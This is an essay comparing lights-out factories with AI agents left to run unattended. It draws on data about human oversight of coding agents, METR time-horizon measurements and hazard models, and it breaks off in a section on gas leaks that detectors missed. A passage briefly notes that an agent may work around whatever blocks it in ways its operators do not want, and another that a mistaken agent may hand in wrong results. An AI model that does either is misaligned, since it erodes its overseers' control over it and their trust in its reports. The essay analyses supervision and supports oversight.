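# What goes wrong when AI agents run unattended: evidence from lights-out factories

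## Factories and AI agents that run without people

A lights-out factory, or dark factory, is a plant, or a single shift in a plant, that produces goods with no people on the floor. The name comes from the machines' ability to work in the dark, and an empty plant can also save on heating and air conditioning. According to TWI, a British engineering research organisation, firms began by loading their machines at the end of the day shift and letting them run until they finished the job. Later, firms fed the machines automatically so that production could continue. Few firms run a whole factory without people. TWI suggests this may be because people are still the best way to solve production problems as they come up.

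Companies have started to run AI agents in a similar way. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of AI that produces text and code) that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a terminal, a browser or a database. Somebody gives it a job and then does something else. Factories have worked this way for more than four decades, so they are an obvious place to look for what can go wrong. But factories have rarely run entirely without people, and agents only sometimes do.

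### Night shifts

Most lights-out production is a night shift in an otherwise ordinary plant. The Wall Street Journal's *Working Without Workers* (2002) described ABA-PGT, a Connecticut plastics company where 14 injection-moulding machines made gears overnight and dropped them into boxes for staff to collect in the morning. ABA-PGT's president, Samuel Pierson, had first tried this in 1974 with two machines behind a partition, but gave up because the machines could not stay precise for hours at a time. At Evans Findings, a metal-stamping firm in Rhode Island, machines ran unattended for the second shift, from 3 p.m. to 10:30 p.m., though lights-out running accounted for only about 5% of the firm's products. The owner of a mould-making business told Michigan Public (2011) that the operators went home at the end of the shift, while the machines kept cutting steel in the empty building.

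Much the same is true today. *「ダークファクトリー」を訪ねて AIが支える中国の24時間連続スマート製造* (People's Daily Online, 2026) describes a reporter's visit to a Chinese machining plant at ten in the evening. The reporter saw hardly anyone, only driverless carriers bringing parts to about ten large machine tools.

People do a good deal of work before they leave a factory to run unattended. Fabco-Air, a Florida maker of pneumatic parts, sets up its machines during the day and tests each job before letting it run through the night or weekend, according to its director of operations in Machine Design's *Barely There* (2023). The same article calls plants with end-to-end automation the exception, and cost is one reason. In the 1980s, IBM managers imagined assembling printers without people, but Steve Ward of IBM told The Wall Street Journal that "to get the last person out cost a ton of money". IBM gained more by designing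 products that were easier to assemble.

### FANUC

The best-known lights-out manufacturer is FANUC, a Japanese company that makes industrial robots and the numerical controls that steer machine tools. The chronology in its company profile (FANUC, 2024) dates unmanned machining at night to 1980. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of machines that build machines, adds that the robot plant FANUC opened in January 1981 ran one or two of its three daily shifts unattended. According to the chronology, in 2002 FANUC put into practical use robot cells, groups of machine tools with robots to load and unload them, that could run unmanned for 720 hours (30 days) continuously. After interviewing the system's designer, Kusuda (2008) argued in *Direct input and output system* that the equipment for storing and moving parts made the unmanned factory possible, though the robots got most of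 the attention.

FANUC's long unmanned runs are mainly for machining, which means cutting metal parts to shape. FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes a plant that opened in 2018 with 13 systems of cells, each with four to six machine tools and four to six robots. A camera finds the workpiece, and a robot hand grips it and places it in the machine. If the camera fails to find the part, the system repeats the step instead of stopping, because small stoppages are the main threat to a long run. FANUC says visual inspection and the inspection of screws are still hard to automate there.

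People also work in FANUC's assembly plants, where they put heavy units together alongside robots. At one plant in Oshino, where robots make robots, Jonathan Tilley of McKinsey counted four supervisors per shift. At Tsukuba, FANUC controls temperature and humidity partly to protect workers from heatstroke. Design World repeated a boast by a FANUC vice president in America that the company turns off the heat and air conditioning as well as the lights, which may be true of some other buildings.

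Nearly all these figures come from FANUC itself. The cells allow 720 hours of running, but the figures don't include how often one has run that long. The machine-tool maker Mazak set the same target for a cell with a FANUC robot at its British plant. Its machining manager said in *e-Bot Cell proves itself at MAZAK* (2008) that 720 hours "runs off the lips quite easily" until one considers everything that has to last as long, from cutting fluid to spare tools. Mazak also had an operator nearby, running the next machine.

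### Xiaomi's plant in Changping

The phone maker Xiaomi opened a plant in Beijing's Changping district in early 2024. Xinhua's *China's Xiaomi opens new factory in Beijing* (2024) reported that the plant covers 81,000 square metres and can make around 10 million phones a year, with robots doing most of the work. Assembling phones is more intricate than cutting metal, so the plant is a harder test of automation than a machining shop at night.

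Xiaomi's Changping phone factory is also less empty than its reputation suggests. *'So much to learn from China!'* (2026) reports an October 2026 post in which the Indian industrialist Harsh Goenka praised the factory for making a phone every second with no workers on the shop floor. It also includes Xiaomi's own statement that the plant runs without production workers on the floor. Euronews (2026) had visited in April and reported an automation rate of 81%, with about 220 workers overseeing a 310-metre production line. They inspect phones, step in when something looks wrong and answer for quality. Xiaomi may not count inspectors as production workers, but Changping is better described as a highly automated plant with staff.

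The factory's stated speed also looks too high. SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* calculated that the stated capacity of 10 million phones a year requires making one every 3.15 seconds. Euronews reported roughly 600 phones an hour, or one every six seconds. At that rate, the factory would make about 5.3 million phones a year even if it never stopped, roughly half the stated capacity.

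### AI agents and the dark software factory

An AI agent works in a loop, with each step depending on the result of the last. To repair a program, for example, it might open some files, change a few lines, run the tests, read the error messages and try again. The run log is a step-by-step record of the agent's reasoning, its actions and their results. Reading the log is the nearest equivalent to walking the factory floor, though a person may do it during the run, afterwards or not at all. An unattended run is a period of operation when no person is watching or expected to step in.

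The factory term came into software in January 2026, when the entrepreneur Dan Shapiro proposed levels of AI-assisted programming modelled on the levels of driving automation. Willison (2026) summarised the six levels, numbered 0 to 5, in *The Five Levels*. Level 0 is "spicy autocomplete", where a programmer accepts suggestions or pastes in snippets. At level 1, the model writes unimportant pieces and a person checks all of it. At level 2, the person and the model program as a pair, and the person still reads every line. At level 3, the model produces most of the code and the person reviews it full-time. At level 4, the person handles specifications and plans, much like a manager, while agents do the work. Level 5 is the dark software factory, which turns specifications into software without any person reading the code.

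Shapiro took the name from FANUC's factory, which he described as "a place where humans are neither needed nor welcome". FANUC claims much less on its own pages, which describe mixed teams of workers and robots. The comparison is also slightly inaccurate, because people in a dark software factory may well be at their desks all day but no longer read the code. Shapiro knew only a handful of teams working this way, all with fewer than five people. Willison later named one he had seen himself, at the software company StrongDM.

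Ordinary agent products have moved the same way. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists features that let two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, work in the background or work continuously through a queue of tasks. People step in only when something fails, which Osmani calls "management by exception".

### How closely people supervise agents

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions with its models. For Claude Code, the study measured turns, each running from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so most turns were too short for anyone to go home while the agent worked. In early January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes, up from a threshold of under 25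 minutes in late September. The threshold fell somewhat after mid-January, when the number of users was growing fast.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving every step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, but users may be less vigilant than it suggests. Experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks that need more input, as Anthropic notes. An interruption also shows only that someone was watching at that moment, and it is unknown whether anyone was watching during the other 91% of turns.

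Anthropic also sampled nearly a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built. A person seemed to be involved in 73% of them. Involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. A cautious manager would want roughly the opposite, although approving each step becomes less practical as the steps multiply. A Claude model classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the involvement figures are upper limits, and more than a quarter of the actions probably had nobody involved. Only 0.8% of the sampled actions appeared irreversible.

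Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it. Each instruction led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. People with more expertise in the task got more actions from each instruction.

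There are no comparable figures for the agent runs most like a lights-out shift, the ones with nobody at the keyboard. The June study left out non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity, and the February figures on turns, approvals and interruptions cover only interactive sessions. Anthropic could see single actions by customers' agents but could not join them into whole runs.

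### Three meanings of "nobody watching"

Anthropic argues that oversight requires only "being in a position to intervene when it matters", not approving every action. A firm can lack a person in that position when nobody is present, nobody reads the monitoring, or nobody can act in time. It can have any one of these problems without the others.

In 2002, Air Products, an American maker of industrial gases, ran many of its small plants with nobody on site. But when a motor overheated or a valve stuck, a signal went to an operator miles away, who tried to restart the process from a home computer and drove to the plant if that failed. If danger was imminent, safety systems shut the plant down without waiting for the operator.

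By contrast, a programmer who has turned on automatic approval and is answering email while the agent works is present but not reading the run log.

Whether a person can intervene in time depends on how far away they are and how fast the machine or agent acts. Fabco-Air's operators can monitor their machines by phone at night, but a stopped machine stays stopped until one of them decides to drive in, which may not be worthwhile if only two hours of work are left on the job. Distance hardly matters with agents, because anyone with a connection can halt a run, but an agent can act before a person has time to stop it. Even someone reading the log line by line learns of a wrong email to a customer only after the agent has sent it.

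### What lights-out and over-automated plants can show

An over-automated factory is a staffed plant that uses machines for work they cannot do reliably. General Motors in the 1980s and Tesla in 2018 are the famous cases. These plants are a useful control because the absence of people cannot explain their failures. If a kind of fault caused damage there even with staff next to the machines, having someone present is not enough to prevent it.

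Lights-out factories provide evidence about what happens when people are absent, but their record makes unattended work look better than it is, because firms choose which jobs to run unattended. Fabco-Air runs a job unattended only after proving it during the day. Mazak kept its more complex parts, such as shafts with deep holes that metal chips might clog, on the lathe with an operator. A night without faults may therefore only mean that the firm chose an easy job. A fault at night also doesn't show that the absence of people caused it, since tools break when operators are present too. The fairest comparison would be the same job on the same machine with and without people, but published accounts rarely include one.

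Having people present also causes problems. When Pierson returned to lights-out production in the 1990s, he put it in a separate building to stop people from fiddling with the machines. He said workers find ways to keep a faulty process going, and he preferred to find a dead machine in the morning and look for the root cause.

### Faults and how long they last

A monitor is a sensor, program or AI model that watches a process and can raise an alarm or stop it. A miss is a real fault that the monitor fails to signal, and a false alarm is a signal when there is no fault. Making a monitor more sensitive usually means fewer misses and more false alarms. A silent failure is a fault during which every automatic indicator still reports normal operation, either because all the monitors missed it or because nobody had installed one for that kind of fault.

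Manbir Sodhi, an engineering professor at the University of Rhode Island, told The Wall Street Journal about a small machine shop that had been running well at night when it took an order for parts in a costly alloy. One night a die, the tool that bends the metal, broke. The machine had no way of alerting anyone, and the staff found the mess on the floor in the morning. Sodhi said that night cost the shop its profit for the quarter.

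The die could also have broken at noon, but the empty building changed the time to detection, which runs from the start of a fault until someone, or something able to act, knows of it. Repair time starts only after that. Jin (2026), in *Xiaomi показала завод будущего, который учится и становится умнее*, reported that software at Changping had cut the time for clearing faults from two hours to three minutes. That saves a lot of time on detected faults, but an undetected defect can go on spoiling phones at 600 an hour.

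A silent failure usually goes undetected until people come back and look. That could be after a night at Evans Findings, a weekend at Fabco-Air, or up to 30 days in a FANUC cell if it ever runs its full 720 hours. Most agent runs are far shorter, but an agent can take dozens of different actions in the time a lathe needs to finish one part, so hours are a poor measure of how much can go wrong.

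## How long a process can run before it needs a person

Most stoppages in an automated plant are small. A part slips out of a gripper, two parts jam in a chute, or a cutting tool snaps or wears until its cuts are the wrong size. Sometimes a casting arrives upside down and the control program has no instruction for that case. A nearby operator can clear many of these stops within a minute and may not bother to record them. When the plant is unattended at night, the same jam can stop the machine until morning, so the length of an unattended run depends on trivial faults as much as on serious ones.

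### The chance of an undisturbed night

Engineers often express reliability as mean time between failures (MTBF), which is running time divided by the number of failures. A station (one machine, robot or conveyor in a line) that runs for 5,000 hours and fails ten times has an MTBF of 500 hours. On an unattended shift, a failure is any stop that needs a person to clear it.

In the simplest model, a station is equally likely to fail at any moment, however long it has been running. Its failure rate is then 1/MTBF per hour, and its chance of surviving a very short interval of δ hours is 1 − δ/MTBF. A run of T hours contains T/δ of these intervals, so the chance of surviving them all is (1 − δ/MTBF)^(T/δ). As δ shrinks towards zero, this approaches exp(−T/MTBF), where exp(x) means e (about 2.718) to the power x.

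If a line needs all N of its stations, and they fail independently of each other, their chances multiply:

P(undisturbed run) = exp(−NT/MTBF)

A line of 50 stations, each with an MTBF of 500 hours, has about a 30% chance of running undisturbed through a 12-hour night, because NT/MTBF is 50 × 12 / 500 = 1.2 and exp(−1.2) is about 0.30. Each station on its own would have an almost 98% chance. For the line to have a 99% chance, NT/MTBF has to fall to about 0.01, so each station would need an MTBF of about 59,700 hours, or nearly seven years of continuous running. Even that line would have only a 55% chance of completing the 720 hours that FANUC gives for its robot cells.

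Losses also depend heavily on the plant's layout. If any stop lasts until morning, a single line of 50 stations would lose about 42% of the night's production on average, because the first failure halts everything. The same 50 machines working separately, each making its own parts, would lose only about 1.2%. This helps to explain why a plastics firm such as ABA-PGT could leave 14 moulding machines running overnight. If one failed, the firm lost only the gears that machine would have made.

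A line can also run longer unattended if its machines recover by themselves. If each station in the 50-station line could clear nine out of ten of its own stoppages, the chance of an undisturbed night would rise from 30% to 89%. This is the same gain as making every station ten times more reliable, and it is probably cheaper. FANUC's system recovers by itself when it repeats a step after its camera fails to find a part. An AI agent can do much more, including looking for a way around whatever is blocking it, but its operators may not always want this.

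The formula assumes that stations fail at a constant rate and independently of each other. A constant rate suits random jams better than wear. A tool that typically lasts 60 hours is unlikely to fail in its first 12, so staff who fit a new one before going home remove most of the risk from wear. Mistakes in a new set-up, however, tend to appear early, which is a good reason to test a job during the day. Stations also don't always fail independently. A power cut or a bad batch of castings can stop many of them at once, which makes undisturbed nights somewhat more common than the formula predicts and the bad nights worse.

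### Why Japanese plants could run untended

The best-known evidence on how firms achieve long runs comes from *Postindustrial Manufacturing* (1986), in which Ramchandran Jaikumar of Harvard Business School compared 35 flexible manufacturing systems in the United States with 60 in Japan. Each system is a group of computer-controlled machine tools, linked by automatic handling equipment, that can switch between making different parts. "Untended" was the usual word at the time for running with nobody there.

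| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Systems studied | 35 | 60 |
| Time to develop a system (years) | 2.5 to 3 | 1.25 to 1.75 |
| Machines per system | 7 | 6 |
| Types of part per system | 10 | 93 |
| Annual volume per part | 1,727 | 258 |
| Parts produced per day | 88 | 120 |
| New parts introduced per year | 1 | 22 |
| Systems that ran untended | 0 | 18 |
| Utilisation rate | 52% | 84% |
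| Metal-cutting time per day (hours) | 8.3 | 20.2 |

None of the American systems ran untended, while 18 of the Japanese systems did. One might expect untended plants to make a few simple parts over and over again. But the Japanese systems made nine times as many types of part as the American ones and introduced 22 new parts for every one in America. They also had slightly fewer machines. (The utilisation rates exaggerate the similarity in working days: 8.3 hours is 52% of a 16-hour day, whereas 20.2 hours is 84% of a full 24.)

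Jaikumar thought the difference came from management, because the two countries had much the same technology. In Japan, a small team of engineers stayed with a system after installing it. They looked for events that would require someone to step in, and changed the programs, tools and fixtures until those events stopped happening. People left only after that. In the American plants, the engineers tended to move on to other projects, and those who took over the system were reluctant to alter it.

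In the formula's terms, the Japanese engineers were raising the MTBF one cause of failure at a time. This takes skilled labour. A process may run untended overnight because people have already dealt with most of what goes wrong, so an untended night shift doesn't show that the process needs no people. Jaikumar compared existing plants, and the firms with the best engineers may also have been the ones willing to try running untended, so we can't tell from his study how much the engineers' work contributed. Still, his explanation fits how firms such as Fabco-Air work today, which is to prove each job while somebody is there to watch.

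### Two plants that were full of people

General Motors opened its Hamtramck assembly plant in Detroit in 1985 as a showcase for automation. Although the plant was staffed, it was still working at about half its capacity a year after opening.

Most of the famous stories about Hamtramck rest on a single article, *When GM's robots ran amok*, which The Economist published in 1991. It described robots that dismembered each other, smashed cars, sprayed paint everywhere and fitted the wrong equipment, and driverless parts carriers that often broke down. The article is also the source of the half-capacity figure and of the complaint that GM's computers produced so much data that workers had no time to read it, and so could not adjust the robots soon enough. The account of software stoppages comes from Maryann Keller's *Rude Awakening* (1989), a book about GM's decline, which describes the line standing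 still while technicians tried to debug the programs.

These anecdotes are good evidence that such things happened at Hamtramck, but not of how often. People could tell the same story about a robot whether it smashed one windscreen or one every day. The lost capacity is more informative because it includes the effects of every cause, although some of it may have come from the normal trouble of opening a large plant.

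Tesla had similar trouble with its Model 3 in 2017 and 2018. It planned to make 5,000 cars a week by the end of 2017, but built only 2,425 in the entire final quarter. Elon Musk, its chief executive, told CBS News in April 2018 that a complicated network of conveyor belts carrying parts had not worked, and that Tesla had removed it.

Tesla also had a robot, which Musk called the "flufferbot", for placing fibreglass insulation mats on top of battery packs. The robot struggled to pick up the soft, floppy material, which is easy for a human hand. Musk later said that Tesla tested cars with and without the mats, found no noticeable difference in noise, and got rid of both the mats and the robot. Engineers had spent months automating a step that the car didn't need. Removing the step was better than improving the robot because it eliminated a possible cause of line stoppages. The well-known accounts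 of Hamtramck give much less detail about which machines GM removed.

All these failures were easy to notice without a sensor. When a robot smashed a car or a conveyor stopped, staff must often have noticed within seconds. Both companies had staff on the floor and engineers on call, but they still lost months of production because the machines failed too often for the staff to keep up. Leaving the machines alone at night would have made the same stoppages longer.

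### METR's time horizons

Nobody publishes an MTBF for AI agents. The nearest measure is the time horizon, devised by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of the tasks an agent can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. A 50% horizon of two hours means the agent would probably succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires the agent to succeed four times out of five.

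To measure an agent's time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to estimate the time. It then runs the agent about six times on each task and fits a curve of success rate against task length. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

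A time horizon is therefore not the time an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour task may take them much less than two hours. METR also counts only work that can't be split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, much like 50 machines working separately. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each of eight unrelated jobs has a 17% chance of getting all eight right, but it finishes more than six on average.

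Also unlike a factory, METR measures whether the finished work is correct rather than whether the agent stopped. A jammed conveyor stops, but an agent that has made a mistake may carry on and hand in the result.

Horizons have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the figure literally, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had too few very long tasks to tell the best models apart.

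METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, as summarised in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, estimated that the best public models had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours (range 5 to 61) and an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half (range 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes). METR thought the companies' unreleased models could probably reach 16 hours or more at 50%, and three to four hours at 80%. These estimates covered February and March 2026. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

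Stronger models have come out since, and METR has added longer tasks. In its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote that these abilities were also becoming more difficult to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. This is a worry for unattended runs because an agent needs judgment when it meets a case nobody planned for.

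The horizons are also imprecise. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the differences between individual people, could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Their growth rate, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

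### Ord's constant-hazard model

The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that METR's results resembled the simplest model of machine failure. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed that an agent that has succeeded so far has the same chance of failing, called the hazard, in each minute that the task would take a person. If the hazard is constant, the success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life.

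This is the factory formula with human working time in place of machine hours. If T50 is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is (1/2)^(t/T50). The horizon for any other success rate p is then:

Tp = T50 × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

By this calculation, the horizon at 80% reliability is 0.32 of the 50% horizon, and at 99% it is about one-seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, makes the horizon about ten times shorter. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours could be trusted at the 99% level only with tasks that take a person about ten minutes.

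Ord also suggested a mechanism. A long task may be a series of steps that must all succeed, like the stations on a production line. In that case, an agent with a 50% chance of getting Monday's work right has only a 25% chance of getting both Monday's and Tuesday's right. Ord pointed out that this assumes agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. An agent that noticed and fixed its errors would do better.

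People seemed to do better in METR's data. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate would fall to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. People may be better at correcting themselves, but Ord warned that the group also included people of different abilities, which would flatten the curve even if each person had a constant hazard.

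### How well the model has held up

Ord's model fitted reasonably well at first. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in the original study, METR measured 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to his model's 0.32, given the noise. The ratios for later AI models have been further from 0.32. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) posted METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. The 2026 figures of 12 hours and 1.5 hours give a ratio of about 0.13.

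The 2026 ratio alone doesn't rule out Ord's model, because its two horizons are so uncertain. An 80% horizon of 2 hours 40 minutes and a 50% horizon of about eight hours would fit the model, and both are within METR's ranges. But the observed ratios are all too low for the model. Across recent AI models, Metavert puts the 80% horizon at between a tenth and a quarter of the 50% horizon, while Ord's model predicts about a third.

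Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted another researcher's analysis, which used the more general Weibull distribution. The chance of success becomes exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the scale and k the shape. If k is 1, the hazard is constant. If k is below 1, the hazard appears to fall as the task goes on, and if k is above 1, it rises, as it does for a tool that wears out. The estimates of k for AI models clustered around 0.6, all significantly below 1. The estimate for people was about 0.37.

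A lower k makes an agent better at very long tasks but worse at short ones than its half-life suggests. Here are the horizons that the two formulas predict for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours:

| Success rate required | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |

The Weibull prediction for 80% is much closer to METR's hour and a half. The last row needs more caution because nobody has measured a 99% horizon. METR says that measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could spoil the result. METR's own curve fits the existing data slightly better than the Weibull does, but gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer. Ord concluded that horizons at this level are "deeply uncertain". This is a problem because a firm would want roughly 99%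 reliability before leaving agents unattended. The 50-station line was also held to 99%, but that calculation started from a failure rate that engineers can count.

The two formulas also give different estimates of how soon agents will become reliable. If horizons double every four months, the rate Newsroom America gives, then under a constant hazard the 99% horizon reaches a given length about two years after the 50% horizon does. With a k of 0.6, the lag is nearly three and a half years.

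### Whether an agent becomes safer as it goes

A falling hazard in METR's curve doesn't show that after six hours without a failure, an agent is less likely to fail in the seventh, because different tasks may have different risks.

Suppose half of an agent's tasks are hard, with a constant failure rate of 1 per hour, and half are easy, with a rate of 0.1. The agent fails on 36% of the tasks during the first hour, but on only 25% of the remaining tasks during the second. The percentage falls because most of the hard tasks have already failed, leaving mostly easy ones, even though no individual task has become safer. Ord warned about this in a footnote to his original paper.

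*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a curve of the kind METR fits can come from tasks whose hazards fall, stay constant or rise, depending on how much the tasks differ from each other. Zhao proved that even a perfectly measured curve's slope sets only a minimum for k within a single task.

Running the same task more than once can show whether the hazard changes during the task. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task, so the chance that both short runs succeed should equal the chance that the long run succeeds. If the hazard falls during a task, two short successes should be less likely than one long success, and if it rises, they should be more likely.

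Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. The results pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models in METR's older release and, in the newer release, for three of the five leading models that Zhao could test in the same way. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but kept only tasks with measured human times, the results did not point to a rising hazard for any of the ten leading models. The test also assumes that a long task resembles a short one that continues for longer, and that tasks of different lengths have the same mix of difficulty.

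Even a rising hazard has more than one explanation. Early mistakes in a task may cause later ones, or tasks that take a person longer may be disproportionately harder for an agent. Researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths to find out. For now, six hours without an apparent problem don't justify leaving an agent unattended for a seventh.

Human time is also an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) is a re-analysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between two and 30 minutes of human time, but outside that range longer tasks were steadily harder. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are a tenfold increase. If some minutes add almost no difficulty, the risk per human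 minute can't be exactly constant.

### Horizons in real work

METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs because they have clear instructions and an automatic check of the result, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work. In November 2026, OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, a report on how its own researchers use agents. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs (the long computations that produce a model) but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. Success evidently depended heavily on the kind of job, as it does in a machine shop.

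*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's measurements with OpenAI's and Google's figures for real work. Naam extrapolated METR's 80% horizon to 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own work and 177 times Google's, which implies real-work horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. When Naam matched the models more closely, the benchmark figures were still 33 and 41 times higher.

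The exact multiples are uncertain. Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolated from a general score of AI ability, and Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Even so, 12 minutes is only about an eighth of the hour and a half that METR measured for older models. A manager who wants four successes in five should probably assume that the limit is minutes of human work, unless there is evidence about the particular job.

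That evidence can make a large difference, because agents are quite consistent on any one task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which all of a model's runs of a task ended the same way 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Another study that Zhao cites found that the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding four times in a row is about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter than the length at which it has an even chance of succeeding once. If the risk of failure per minute were constant, it would be four times shorter.

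A 50% horizon is thus an average over jobs that an agent nearly always gets right and jobs that it nearly always gets wrong. Someone who can tell them apart, which trial runs can help with, can leave the agent alone for much longer than that average on the jobs it gets right. Jaikumar's engineers did something similar before they left their machines, but it was easier for them because a machining system makes the same part hundreds of times, while an agent's next task is often one it has never tried.

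## What people notice that instruments miss

People in a staffed plant catch some faults by accident, including faults that trial runs and sensors miss because nobody had seen them before or thought to measure them. In Sodhi's machine shop, for example, an operator at the next machine would probably have heard the die break without being told to listen for it.

Incidental detection happens when a person who is in the factory for another reason hears, smells or sees something that no sensor measures. A driver delivering parts might smell hot oil, or a cleaner might find a puddle under a pump. Nobody plans for this, so a firm that sends its staff home may lose it without realising.

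Most of the evidence comes from staffed pulp mills, nuclear power plants and offshore gas platforms rather than lights-out factories. It can show what people on site noticed, but not what happens once everyone has gone.

### From the machine to the control room

In *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), the Harvard social scientist Shoshana Zuboff described pulp-mill operators who had moved from the machinery to computerised control rooms. One operator used to listen to the boiler and judge the fire by its colour, but in the control room had only numbers to go by. Zuboff called the older way of working, which relied on physical cues, "action-centered work" (Los Angeles Times review, 1988). The fieldwork dates from the early 1980s, according to the management research podcast Talking About Organizations.

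*Computerized Manufacturing and Sensory Perception*, by Bohle, Milkau and Rose, discusses workers who had a feel for certain materials and used the sound of a machine as a guide. In *Computerization of the Control Function in a Process Industry*, Weikert, Persson and colleagues (1993) studied what happens when computers take over control-room functions at a Swedish pulp company. They listed the operators' mental picture of the process among the things that change.

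Operators lost some observations when they moved to the control room, but they also gained new ones. Shoshana Zuboff's website defines "informating", a word the book introduced, as the process by which digital systems turn events and objects into information. A sensor can measure the temperature inside a sealed vessel, which nobody can see or smell, and an operator at a screen can compare readings from opposite ends of a mill.

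Interviews like Zuboff's are good evidence that operators used sounds and smells and missed having them afterwards, but weak evidence of how many faults they had caught that way. People whose skills are losing value also have a reason to stress how much those skills mattered.

### How nuclear operators monitor a plant

Control room operators are cut off from most of the plant's smells and sounds, but they do more than wait for an alarm. For *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant* (2000), Mumaw, Roth, Vicente and Burns studied operators at two nuclear plants during normal running. They found that the hard part was picking out the findings that mattered from a noisy background and following them up, rather than spotting a faint abnormal reading among steady ones.

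Operators at both plants had developed similar ways of coping, although their control rooms had different equipment. They made important information stand out, cut down on meaningless changes and created information the displays did not give them. For example, an operator might tighten an alarm limit for a few hours to get an early warning about one tank.

What people notice depends partly on what they know. An operator may recognize a low flow reading as harmless because colleagues have shut down a pump for repairs, but worry about the same reading if they haven't. An alarm with a fixed limit goes off in both cases unless somebody has programmed it to distinguish them. Operators learn such things by helping to run the plant, so someone who sees it only when an alarm sounds will have trouble learning them.

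### Gas leaks that detectors missed

Unlike the mills and power plants, the offshore oil and gas industry has a count of incidents. After the Piper Alpha platform disaster in 1988, the official inquiry recommended a shared database of leaks, and the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) started one in October 1992. According to *The Offshore Hydrocarbon Releases (HCR) Database* (Bruce, 1995), the reporting form included questions about which types of detector had gone off and whether anyone had seen, heard or smelled the leak.

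Hilditch and McNay, in *Addressing the Problem of Poor Gas Leak Detection Rates*, analysed the gas releases in this database up to the end of 2015. Fixed detectors, the ones permanently mounted on the platform, missed almost half of them:

| Size of release | Recorded releases | Found by fixed detectors | Missed by fixed detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 152 | 97 | 36% |
| Significant | 1,409 | 770 | 45% |
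| Minor | 1,058 | 482 | 54% |
| All | 2,619 | 1,349 | 48.5% |

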